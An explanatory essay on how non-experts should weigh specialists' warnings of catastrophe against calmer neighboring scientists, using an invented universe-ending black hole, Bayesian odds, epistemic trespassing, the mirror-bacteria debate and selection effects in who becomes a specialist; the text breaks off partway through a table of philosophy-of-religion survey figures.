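# How much to trust a field's specialists when they warn of catastrophe and other scientists are unconcerned

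## The warning about a black hole, and the terms needed to discuss it

When scientists disagree about a danger, people outside science have to decide whom to believe without being able to check the science themselves. This problem belongs to social epistemology, the part of the theory of knowledge that deals with what people learn from one another. It is especially awkward when a small field predicts a catastrophe and the larger fields around it carry on as usual. Here, "specialists" are the people who study the alleged danger. "Wider scientists" are researchers in neighboring fields who know relevant science but do not study this danger. "Outsiders" are people who cannot judge the technical arguments but still have to decide whom to believe.

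Suppose that astronomers who study one rare kind of black hole announce that one will destroy the universe. They have done the calculations, they agree with one another, and they are frightened. Physicists at the same universities, who know a great deal about gravity and quantum theory, are unconcerned. A schoolteacher with no training in astronomy or physics reads about this in the newspaper and wonders how worried to be.

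The case is invented, but real science has come fairly close to it. Martin Rees, Britain's astronomer royal, wrote in *On the Future* that some physicists had raised the possibility of accelerator experiments destroying the Earth or even the universe, as Powell (2018) reported for NBC News. Theorists have also proposed a chain reaction in which mini black holes set off a collapse of the universe, and they are trying to explain why this has not happened, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Super-Small Black Holes Haven't Destroyed the Universe*. Dejan Stojkovic has studied how many tiny black holes it would take. He found the event wildly unlikely, according to the University at Buffalo's *The quantum bubble that could destroy the universe* (2025), but he thinks people have to face what a calculation shows, however crazy it looks. Since a claim this strange can be the subject of ordinary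 technical work, the schoolteacher cannot decide what to do with it from its strangeness alone.

### Three histories behind the same calm

The schoolteacher most needs to know how the physicists came to be unconcerned. If several of them worked through the astronomers' calculation and found an error, such as a term with the wrong sign, the warning has lost its support. She should then give up most of her worry, keeping only as much as her doubts about the physicists' check justify. Scientists do carry out this kind of work. An essay in Scientific American praised those who spent years refuting the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would make dangerous black holes, when they would rather have been doing other research.

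Or perhaps the physicists heard the claim, thought it absurd and went back to work. Their lack of concern would then be weaker evidence against the claim, but still evidence. A scientist writing for Project Syndicate complained that each of his essays brings letters from a dozen self-proclaimed messiahs, whose ideas either contain no higher mathematics or, in the case of the people alarmed about black holes, contain meaningless mathematics. Someone who gets such letters is right to throw most of them away unread, and over the years he probably becomes fairly good at recognizing nonsense. But the same habit would lead him to throw away a sound warning that resembled the unsound ones. The schoolteacher should believe the claim somewhat less, and she should want to know what would have made the physicists read the paper.

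The physicists may also never have looked at the calculation. They have their own problems, nobody asked them to referee it, and when a reporter telephoned they said that they were not losing sleep. The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a driver who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to someone nearby describe the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A physicist who has not looked at the calculation is like that speaker. The physicist's calm gives the schoolteacher no reason to change what she believed after the astronomers' announcement, but it does give her a reason to ask that some physicist read the paper.

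All three histories would lead a newspaper to report that most physicists are not worried, and a survey might not distinguish them either. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) concludes that an analyst who can get truthful answers from experts, but knows nothing about the information behind those answers, cannot interpret them. For example, suppose the claim is that two hidden coins match. A person who has seen only the left coin puts the chance at one half, and so do a person who has seen only the right coin and a person who has seen neither. The first two could settle the matter by talking to each other, while the third has nothing to contribute, but all three give the same answer. The paper's remedy is to get the experts to interpret one another's beliefs.

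### Choosing between experts

The schoolteacher faces what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called the novice/2-expert problem. A novice hears incompatible claims from two people who both appear to be experts. She either has no opinions in their field or doesn't trust her opinions enough to test anyone else's against them. She lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to make up her mind. The question is whether she can justifiably find one of the two more credible while remaining a novice.

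Scientists can judge their colleagues more easily than a novice can. A physicist can check whether another physicist tends to be right about matters that she has studied herself, and then rely on the colleagues who pass that test to judge people whose work is further from her own. This method depends on her having opinions about the subject already, and a novice has none. Listening to the arguments doesn't solve the problem, because much of any expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot determine. Even a novice who accepted every premise would struggle to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and the rival expert will usually say that they don't.

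Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has a substantial stock of true beliefs about the main questions of a field, many more than most people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. In the weak sense, an expert thoroughly knows the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it. Two experts in the weak sense can flatly disagree, and then at least one of them is wrong about the question the novice wants answered. Degrees and job titles are better evidence that someone knows the research than that they have drawn the right conclusion from it.

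Goldman's two experts each claim to know the answer. The black-hole case is more complicated in this respect, because the physicists may never have claimed to know it. Treating them as the opposing side in a debate assumes they have an opinion that they may not hold.

John Hardwig, another philosopher, thought the novice's position was very bad, though he did not think it made her irrational. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) began by observing that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational if a layman has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim. Deferring is rational even if the layman has not done the research, could not do or assess it, and does not understand it, since the opinions he would form by thinking for himself would be cruder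 and less reliable.

This trust is blind in that the layman does not see the evidence and often could not. More worryingly, Hardwig held that someone who lacks an expert's knowledge also cannot tell whether that person really is an expert, beyond spotting the more obvious quacks. He can ask other experts, but then he is relying on them. He can sometimes object that an expert is biased or acting in bad faith, and Hardwig allowed that such objections count for more from a layman than from the expert's peers, who can simply test the argument. When even the best experts disagree, a rational layman has to suspend belief or settle the matter on a basis he admits is not rational.

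That is poor advice for the schoolteacher. If she suspends belief about a catastrophe, she will usually do nothing about it, just as she would if she sided with the physicists.

Goldman replies that novices can have evidence about the experts even when they can have none about the experts' subject. He compares a novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses who contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can still learn whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Similarly, a novice may lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion but have her own reasons for thinking that this expert's grounds are better than the rival's. Goldman lists five sources of such evidence, including track records and signs of interest or bias. He says only that getting this evidence seems possible, not that it is easy or that every novice will manage it.

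The objection to this is that evidence about people does not establish the facts they disagree about. Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* describes Boaz Miller's argument that scientists often announce discoveries on defective evidence, and that their audience cannot tell these cases from those in which the evidence is sound. This seems right, and it counts against the claim that a novice *knows* which expert is correct. It is a much weaker objection if she only wants a sensible probability. A juror who learns that one witness was in another town that night still can't be certain who committed the crime, but he would be foolish to keep trusting both witnesses equally.

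Hardwig also observed that scientists are laymen to one another most of the time. He gives the example of a 1983 particle-physics experiment with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in their own article was arrived at. All 99 were experimentalists, and none could have carried out the theoretical revisions that their results might require. So a physicist who says that the black hole is nothing to worry about may be reporting her own judgement, or passing on that of a colleague who she assumes has looked into it.

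### Odds and the Bayes factor

Deference means moving one's belief towards someone else's because of who holds it, rather than because one has followed the reasons for it. One can defer more to some people than to others, and simple arithmetic shows how far a given opinion should move a belief.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. In a town where it rains on 20 days out of 100, the odds of rain on a day chosen at random are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. To get back to a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both: 1 divided by 5 is 20%. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds:

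odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Suppose that 20 of every 100 days in a town are wet, and that a forecaster named Anna predicts rain on 80% of the wet days and 20% of the dry ones. She is four times as likely to predict rain on a wet day as on a dry one, so her prediction of rain has a Bayes factor of 4. It raises the odds of rain from 1:4 to 4:4, which is an even chance. Counting the days gives the same result. She predicts rain on 16 of the 20 wet days and 16 of the 80 dry days, so half her rain forecasts are false alarms because the town has so many dry days. People tend to expect a higher chance of rain when a forecaster who is right 80% of the time predicts it.

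On the same morning a second forecaster, Ben, says the day will be dry. Ben says "dry" on 90% of dry days and 45% of wet ones, so his "dry" is half as likely if rain is coming, and its Bayes factor for rain is one half. The even odds become 1 to 2, a one-in-three chance of rain. Multiplying the two factors is valid only if Ben's opinion is independent, meaning that he based it on his own look at the sky and it could have differed from Anna's. If he had merely adjusted something he heard her say, multiplying would count some of her evidence twice.

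Now suppose that Ben says "dry" every morning without looking out of the window. His forecast is as likely on a wet day as on a dry one, so its Bayes factor is 1 and the odds stay where Anna's forecast left them. This holds even though Ben would be right on 80 days out of 100, the same as Anna. The physicists who never looked are in Ben's position, because they would have been just as calm if the astronomers were right. If Anna predicted rain every morning, her warnings would also have a Bayes factor of 1.

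Hardwig would have objected to putting an expert's word into this sum at all. He maintained that it gives a layman a reason to believe a claim without being evidence that the claim is true, because the case for the claim is no stronger after the layman hears about it than it was before. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, answers him with a short piece of probability theory, and one of his illustrations happens to be an astrophysicist with a hypothesis about black holes. Write E for "the expert asserts the hypothesis, speaking as an expert", K for "the expert has evidence strong enough to support believing it", and P for the hypothesis itself. The argument needs three conditions:

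- Hearing the assertion makes it more probable that the expert has strong evidence: Pr(K | E) > Pr(K).
- The existence of strong evidence makes the hypothesis more probable: Pr(P | K) > Pr(P).
- For a listener who already knew whether the expert had strong evidence, whichever way that was, hearing the assertion as well would not make the hypothesis less probable.

Given these, a theorem due to Shogenji and Roche yields Pr(P | E) > Pr(P). This means the expert's word raises the probability of the claim or, equivalently, has a Bayes factor greater than 1. Moretti confines the argument to natural science and mathematics, because an economist who forecasts a falling market may help cause the fall. The schoolteacher can ignore that complication, because what experts say about a black hole does not change how it behaves.

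The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which could be a factor of 1.01 or 1,000. Its first condition needs the most scrutiny. If the speaker would have said the same thing without any evidence, the statement doesn't make it more probable that the speaker has some, and the argument fails. This is the formal version of the blindfold point. Moretti also concedes that Hardwig might have meant evidence for the scientific community as a whole. On that reading Hardwig has a point, because a physicist who repeats another's result adds nothing to the evidence physicists already have, even if the schoolteacher learns something new.

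### What the size of the claim changes

The arithmetic so far doesn't depend on how bad the rain would be. Suppose the odds of rain are 1 to 2, as Anna and Ben left them, and a couple is having an outdoor wedding that day. A marquee costs £1,000, and a downpour without one would do £10,000 worth of damage. Hiring the marquee makes sense at any chance of rain above 10%, so the couple should hire it, although on an ordinary Tuesday nobody would spend £1,000 to guard against a one-in-three chance of getting wet. The wedding changes what the couple should do about the forecast but doesn't make rain more likely.

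The destruction of the universe is the extreme case of this. Ignoring a true warning would mean losing everything, so even a low probability can justify some effort, and paying three physicists to spend a month on the astronomers' calculation would be cheap. But the size of the loss is not evidence that it is coming, and the astronomers would not become more credible by predicting a larger one.

The stakes can affect the evidence indirectly, by influencing people's decisions about whether to speak. Philosophers of science call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", and they disagree about whether it should influence what scientists tell the public. In Miller and Freiman's survey, Franco argues that it should. Where public disbelief would do great harm, as with climate change, he thinks scientists should make their claims with more certainty, and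 in some cases should require less certainty of themselves before they speak. Steel adds that any values behind such a choice should be ones the public has settled democratically, not the scientists' own. John rejects the idea for audiences outside science, and wants scientists to explain openly what the risks of error are and how the results depend on them.

It matters to an outsider which of these rules the astronomers follow. If they announce a danger only when they are 95% sure of it, the announcement is strong evidence that they have found something. If they feel bound to speak at 5%, because the universe is at stake, the same announcement should persuade the schoolteacher much less. Under Franco's rule, a terrifying warning will tend to rest on weaker evidence than a dull finding from the same people. But an astronomer who predicts the end of the universe also risks her reputation,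 so she may wait for better evidence before she says anything. The schoolteacher can't judge from the tone of the announcement how strong the evidence is, so she should ask the astronomers how probable they think the danger is.

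## Finding which field each part of the claim belongs to

Suppose the schoolteacher does ask, and the astronomers tell her 30%. That number combines several judgements, and astronomers are not equally good at all of them. For the universe to end as they describe, the black hole has to exist and be where they say it is. It has to move and affect the matter it meets in the way they expect. Its effects then have to spread through the whole universe instead of dying out somewhere beyond our galaxy. The schoolteacher can ask who is competent to judge each of these parts of the claim.

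Astronomers are best placed to judge whether the black hole exists, because they know what errors their telescopes produce and how often a strange object turns out to be a familiar one seen badly. How it will move and affect matter are questions for gravitational physics. Astronomers who study black holes will have learned a good deal of this, but a physicist who does such calculations all year is more likely to find a mistake in a hard one. Whether an event in one place could destroy everything everywhere is a question for cosmology and fundamental physics, and astronomers can find rare black holes without knowing the answer. It depends on how fast an influence can travel, how space is expanding and whether empty space could change into some other state.

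So the specialists may be experts on only the first link. The newspaper is unlikely to mention this, since it will accurately call them black-hole experts.

This limits how far the astronomers can raise the probability of the whole claim. That probability is the chance that the black hole exists, times the chance that it behaves as described if it exists, times the chance that its effects reach everywhere if it does both. Suppose that before the announcement the schoolteacher put these at 1 in 100, 1 in 5 and 1 in 1,000, which multiply to 2 in a million. After the announcement she raises the first number to 95%, which makes the catastrophe 95 times as likely, at about 1 in 5,300. But as long as she trusts the astronomers only about existence, nothing more they show her can raise it above 1 in 5,000.

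Going from 1% to 95% takes a Bayes factor of about 1,900. If she treated them as experts on everything, she would apply that factor to the whole claim and get roughly 1 in 270, which is almost twenty times too high.

These numbers are invented, and in practice news about one link can change the numbers for the others. If the astronomers have found an object that physicists thought impossible, the physicists' other opinions about it deserve less confidence, and the schoolteacher should raise her second and third numbers somewhat.

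Rejecting the warning also takes less knowledge than issuing it, because the warning depends on every step in the argument being right. An astronomer who knows no cosmology could not properly tell the schoolteacher that the universe will end, but a cosmologist who has never used a telescope could properly tell her not to worry, with a sound argument that no black hole of any kind can affect the whole universe.

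### Concentric circles

A simpler way to decide whom to believe comes from an invented dialogue, posted on an internet forum, about sea monsters that stand for artificial intelligence. Alice learns that her friend Bob belongs to an online community, MoreRight, whose members expect sea monsters to come to life and wipe out humanity. Bob admits that he has only a hobbyist's grasp of the reasoning, and explains his trust by describing concentric circles. MoreRight is in the middle, and most people there are alarmed. Around it is a small academic field called marine intelligence safety, whose members are slightly less alarmed. Next is the older and larger field of marine intelligence, where he guesses that 30% think super-intelligent sea creatures are a real risk. Further out are marine biologists, biologists, scientists and college graduates, with concern falling at each step.

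Bob thinks the inner circles might deserve attention even if nobody else agreed with them, because they study the subject closely while everyone else only glances at it. In the comments, a supporter of the idea compared it to a question about dairy. He would trust food scientists who specialize in dairy most, then other food scientists, then chemists, then physical scientists in general.

As a default this is sensible, and people already follow it when they see a heart specialist about a heart problem. But another commenter pointed out that the innermost circle may not contain the most expertise. MoreRight's founder had no qualifications in the field, and most of its members had learned from him. The dialogue's defender conceded that MoreRight probably had no more expertise than the academics in the next circle, and agreed that the circles shouldn't overlap so neatly. Being close to a subject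 in the sense of caring about it, or talking about it all day, is different from being good at it. (Alice's complaint that people who choose such a field were always going to be worried is a separate problem.)

Other comments discussed how an outsider could tell who is good. One commenter gave the example of two tennis pundits, one with awards and a job at a large television network, the other with a moderately popular YouTube channel. If they disagree about who will win a match, someone who knows nothing about tennis should probably side with the television pundit. The YouTuber might be the better judge, but it takes some knowledge of tennis to see that. Someone replied that the YouTuber may have studied one aspect of the game that most players ignore, which is possible but hard for an outsider to check. The commenter who gave the example said that if he could not follow anyone's arguments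 about AI, he would average the opinions of the people who had built the most impressive systems, because an outsider can see whether a machine works much more easily than which philosopher is right.

Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, supports this. A quack may do as well in a debate as a competent expert, or better, but anyone can check whether a comet appears on the predicted night. However, an achievement shows skill only at that kind of task. Astronomers who have predicted comets have earned trust about what is in the sky. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting whether universes end, so the schoolteacher must rely on weaker evidence for that link.

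The circles also have a more basic fault for the black hole, because they need a single center. Astronomers are at the center on whether it exists, and cosmologists are some way out. On how far the effects would spread, they change places. If the schoolteacher wants to use circles, she has to draw a new set for each link.

### Experts outside their own field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they aren't. One example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel prize for chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran studies and found that the doses did neither. Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and careless science.

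Pauling's trespass was easy to see. Ballantyne thinks that others are harder to notice because they involve "hybridized" questions, which call for evidence or skills from more than one field. What caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous is a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers, and any of them who answers it alone is likely to be trespassing on the other fields. Whether a black hole will destroy the universe is also a hybridized question. Astronomers who conclude that the black hole will destroy the universe because it exists are trespassing on physics, and physicists are trespassing on astronomy if they tell the schoolteacher that the astronomers have probably misread their data.

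Ballantyne thinks an expert needs enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret it. Trespassers may lack the evidence, the skill or both. Once they realize this, they have a reason to become less confident unless they have a good defence. He considers three possible defences but doesn't say how much less confident trespassers should become without one.

A trespasser might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as Ballantyne says of astrology, but the astronomers can hardly say this of cosmology. A trespasser might also say that evidence from his own field settles the matter. Ballantyne thinks this is seldom true of questions still in dispute, and it can't be true for the astronomers, because no observation of the black hole shows how far its effects would spread. Evidence from physics could settle the matter, because the physicists need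 to refute only one step in the argument.

The remaining defence is that the trespasser's skills carry over. In a 1941 experiment that Ballantyne describes, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted better when the target's depth changed. But in a study in Brazil, children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not do similar sums on paper at school. Ballantyne concludes that skills carry over less reliably the further the new task is from the old one, and that people who lack the new field's background knowledge often don't notice when they fail. By this standard, an astronomer deserves some trust on how the black hole will move, since she uses the mathematics of gravity in her own work, but much less on whether empty space could change its state.

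The astronomers did not have to keep quiet. Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate questions outside their field, but objects to their being confident about the answers. The astronomers can state their conclusion conditionally. "We have found the object, and if the cosmologists tell us that such a thing can affect the whole universe, we are in trouble" would not be trespassing. Or they can work with cosmologists, who know the evidence in their own field and can say whether the answer sounds right. Ballantyne compares such collaboration to a right of way across someone else's land. The schoolteacher can check for it by looking for a cosmologist's name on the astronomers' paper.

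Some philosophers think he is too strict. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. To be justified, they say, a trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which involves taking the other field's opinions and debates very seriously. An astronomer who knows the cosmologists' standard objections and has tried to answer them would be in a far better position than one who has never heard of them.

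*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises a different objection, about who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If the astronomers named their specialty "the study of universe-ending black holes", they could call every physicist who disagreed with them a trespasser. Splitting the claim into links gives the schoolteacher some protection against this, because how fast an influence can travel was a question for physics long before anybody founded the new specialty.

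### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

Colleagues from different fields can check one another only if they can talk to each other. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to add to a science, and interactional expertise is enough to have an interesting conversation with the people who do it and to analyze what they are doing. Collins and Evans, sociologists who study scientists, drew the distinction from their own experience. After long fieldwork, they could often discuss a science with its practitioners but could hardly ever do the science themselves.

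Collins and Evans give the example of sheep farmers in the north of England, whose hills received radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, and in some respects they knew more of what mattered than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans say that two groups can combine their knowledge if only one of them is able to converse in the other's field. They say the scientists needed that ability in this case, and that, failing that, the farmers needed a go-between who could speak to both sides.

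The astronomers and physicists need such a person too. A cosmologist may have an excellent argument that ordinary black holes can't affect the whole universe, but the one in question is supposed to be a rare kind, and her argument may assume something that isn't true of it. To find out, she has to understand what the astronomers tell her about the object, though she needn't be able to find one herself. If nobody can do this, each group may be right about its own part of the claim without anyone having checked how the parts fit together.

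Collins and Evans draw different circles from Bob's. In the middle is what they call the core-set, often only a dozen or so scientists whose research bears directly on the dispute. Around it is the rest of the scientific community, and then the public. Collins and Evans hold that scientists have nothing special to offer on a technical question outside their specialty and count as ordinary citizens, so the weight of opinion drops sharply outside the core-set rather than gradually. Scientists just outside the core-set tend to be the most certain, because they hear about the research in simplified form and miss the counter-arguments. Collins and Evans call this "distance lends enchantment".

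This is a reason to discount physicists who are certain that the astronomers have found nothing. It is equally a reason to discount astronomers who are certain about the end of the universe, since they are far from the research on that part of the claim. But treating other scientists as ordinary citizens seems too severe. Collins and Evans themselves allow for "referred" expertise, in which someone who has contributed to one science can often manage a project in a related one because he knows what making a contribution involves. Similarly, a physicist who has never studied this black hole still knows how calculations of that kind go wrong. The schoolteacher should give this physicist's opinion less weight than that of a physicist who has checked the calculation, but more than a neighbour's.

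### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently had a dispute of this kind. Many of the molecules in living things could come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial bacterium built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned against making one unless new evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The article, which had 38 authors, appeared in Science that December alongside a 299-page technical report. Two of the authors, writing for Think Global Health, counted two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies in the group, and said its members came from synthetic biology, immunology, medicine, plant pathology, ecology, evolutionary biology, biosecurity and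 planetary science.

The claim has three main parts. Synthetic biologists and chemists who make mirror molecules can judge whether someone could make a mirror bacterium. Immunologists and plant scientists who study immunity can judge whether the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to stop it. Ecologists and microbiologists can judge whether it would survive and spread outdoors, where viruses and amoebae limit ordinary bacteria but might not attack this one.

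For a long time, the people discussing the idea were mostly competent on the first link. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation to fund. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalled that everybody thought it was cool and that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. A survey of that meeting would have found well-informed people and no alarm, but it would have been nearly worthless as evidence about immunity. Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out in the 1990s that normal life could not attack escaped mirror organisms, but synthetic biologists had not seriously weighed the danger because making such an organism seemed so remote.

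The later warning owed a lot to someone working outside his field. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, known for a technique that spreads genetic changes through wild populations, became worried after reading about immunology and microbial ecology. He knew he was not an expert in all of these subjects, and in 2022 he took the argument to David Relman, an infectious disease and microbiology specialist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took it to immunologists, ecologists and other microbiologists with the same hope, and was disappointed each time. The growing group then asked more experts to refute the hypothesis. This process is close to what Ballantyne recommends, and it gives an outsider a better reason to take the warning seriously than the number of Nobel prizes does.

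Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried when he heard about mirror life in 2024, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after looking at what has to happen before the body makes antibodies. The cells that detect invaders use handed molecules to do so, and might not detect a mirror bacterium at all. He became one of the 38 authors. His first opinion was a poor guide even though it came from the right field, because he had not yet examined the problem.

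Critics have disputed all three links, though not equally strongly. One link is whether anyone could make such an organism, which the 38 authors estimated would take 10 to 30 years. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, is as well placed to judge this as anyone. Zhu (2025) argued in Nature that creating a mirror organism is well beyond present-day science and that restricting basic research now would be premature. Some scientists elsewhere are unconcerned for the same reason. One told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that they did not take the threat seriously at all because no one had come close to making mirror life. This is a good reason not to worry this year, but it has no bearing on what the bacteria would do if they existed, which is most of what the 38 authors were warning about.

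The dispute over immunity is narrower. Zhu cites Derda and colleagues' response to the Science article, which notes that some sugars on a bacterium's surface are less uniform in handedness than proteins or DNA. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules do. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some natural bacteria have capsules containing mirror amino acids, and that mammals make antibodies against them. It concludes that the immune system would not be completely defenseless, but would probably lack the responses that depend on T cells, and that relying on the remaining responses would not be ideal. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from KZ24, British scientific advisers also raised the possibility that mirror structure might make it harder for the bacteria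 to infect ordinary cells.

However, some of the signatories sound too sure. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired the group, predicted that mirror bacteria would completely or almost completely escape the immune system. He was also "absolutely 100 percent sure" that they would resist the viruses that normally kill bacteria. Resistance to viruses depends largely on how molecules fit together, which Szostak, as a chemist, is qualified to judge. On immunity he is relying on colleagues. They are good colleagues to rely on, but an outsider should be only as confident in that claim as the immunologists are.

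The specialists have changed their minds most about whether mirror bacteria could survive outdoors. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Glass says that many of the report's authors at first expected the bacteria to die outside a laboratory for lack of mirror nutrients. Their report concluded that the bacteria would have enough to eat. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas who develops synthetic organisms, still thinks they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. His opinion counts for more on whether anyone can make the organism than on whether it would survive outdoors, though someone who engineers living things may well have learned how fragile they are.

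Institutions have mostly sided with the warning. After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief on the risks. These decisions add little to the evidence about immunity or ecology, because a cautious institution would restrict the work even if it thought the danger fairly unlikely.

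Experiments could provide new evidence without making mirror bacteria. *Microbial Primer* suggests testing how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, which should indicate how well mirror bacteria would grow on ordinary ones. The result would bear directly on Ellington's disagreement with the report.

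## Allowing for who chooses to become a specialist

In the sea-monster dialogue, Alice complained that people who choose to study a danger were always going to be worried about it. The schoolteacher could say the same of the astronomers. Perhaps most students who hear about universe-ending black holes think the idea is silly and study ordinary stars instead, and the newspaper has interviewed the few who stayed. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people who already believe a claim are more likely to enter the field that studies it.

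*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay posted on an internet forum, argues that the best-informed opinions tend to be the most distorted in this way. In its account, students see different evidence by chance. One goes to a lecture by a worried astronomer, for example, while another takes a course about comets. They then choose a field partly by how useful its answers would be, which decision theorists call the value of information. Learning more about the black hole looks more useful to a student who already suspects that it is dangerous. So people who enter the field will, on average, have seen more alarming evidence than those who stay out, and will find the claim more believable.

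The essay assumes that everyone is perfectly rational, starts from the same beliefs and cares about the same things, so any two students who saw the same evidence would agree. Even then, the field fills up with those who happened to see the alarming part of the evidence. Real people also differ in temperament and in what they care about, which could cause further distortions.

The claim most open to question is that believers see more value in the research. Information is worth most to people who are undecided, and someone who is certain of an answer has little reason to spend a career looking for it. But much of the research on a danger is about how to prevent it, which is worth doing only if the danger is real. An astronomer who is sure that the black hole is coming therefore has more reason to study it than one who is sure that it isn't. In other fields the claim is weaker. One commenter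 objected that the mathematics of string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics, is meaningful whether or not it describes our world. The author replied that physicists who believe either that the mathematics is meaningful or that the theory describes our world are more likely to study it than physicists who believe neither. That is probably true, but someone who takes up string theory only for the mathematics does not distort a survey about whether it describes the world.

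Another commenter objected that rational people would not stay divided. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows, and so on. If so, differences due to luck would disappear as soon as the astronomers and physicists compared opinions. The author replied that people would have to share all their beliefs with everyone else faster than anyone formed new ones, and that he had assumed rationality only to show that the bias does not depend on personal failings. This is a fair answer, since astronomers and physicists plainly don't exchange opinions like that. The theorem is still somewhat useful to the schoolteacher, because if the two groups talk at length and still disagree, they probably started from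 different beliefs or somebody is reasoning badly.

### What selection does to the numbers

Suppose first that people end up studying black holes by accident, and that after looking at the evidence, 95% of them would be alarmed if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. One specialist's alarm then has a Bayes factor of 95 divided by 20, or 4.75. If the schoolteacher started at odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance, this alarm raises her estimate to 54%.

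The calculation changes when people choose their field. If 100 students look at the evidence in a world without the danger, 20 will be alarmed and 80 will not. If 80% of the alarmed students take up the subject but only 5% of the calm ones do, the field gains 16 alarmed members and 4 calm ones. Selection has raised the share of alarmed specialists from 20% to 80%. If the danger is real, the same choices raise the share only from 95% to 99.7%. The Bayes factor is now 99.7 divided by 80, or about 1.25, so one alarmed specialist moves the schoolteacher only from 20% to 24%. It would take about seven such specialists, with independent opinions, to move her as far as one did before.

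A calm specialist is now much stronger evidence than an alarmed one. On the same figures, one specialist in five would be calm if there were no danger, but only about one in 300 would be if there were. One calm specialist therefore divides the odds of danger by about 60, enough to offset nearly 20 alarmed colleagues.

People who examined the evidence and then chose a different career would also be worth finding. In the world without the danger, 80 of the 100 students stay out of the field, and only 4 of those (5%) are alarmed. In the world with the danger, 95 students are alarmed, 76 of them enter the field, and the other 19 make up about 80% of those who stay out. So alarm in someone who stayed out has a Bayes factor of about 16 in favor of the danger. The schoolteacher will seldom find such people, because nobody keeps a list of them, but a newspaper could try.

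All this assumes that specialists never change their minds after they enter the field. If 12 of the 16 alarmed specialists learned from years of study that they had been wrong, 4 of the 20 would still be alarmed, which is 20% again. So how much to discount the astronomers depends on whether their work corrects the beliefs they arrived with.

### Philosophers of religion

Surveys of philosophers show what this looks like in a real field. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* cites a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, in which about 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, against 16% of all respondents. The 16% in fact covers only philosophers with doctorates. Kraay (2013), in *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion*, gives the counts for that group as 70 of 101 specialists and 295 of 1,803 overall. PhilPapers' *Preliminary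 Survey results* gives a figure of 14.6% (136 of 931) for faculty at the departments the survey was mainly aimed at.

Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt found the same gap in a separate survey in 2011 and 2012. Their 802 respondents were mostly graduate students and people with doctorates in philosophy, and 271 of them specialized in philosophy of religion. Of these specialists, 73% were theists and 17% atheists, compared with 24% and 52% of the other respondents.

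The latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, found much the same. Its *Survey Results* put theism at 18.9% and atheism at 67% among the 1,770 philosophers who answered the question. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, a blog essay, puts theism at 69.5% among the specialists.

| Survey | Theists among philosophers of religion | Theists in the comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, philosophers with doctorates | 69% of 101 | 16% of 1,803, including the specialists |
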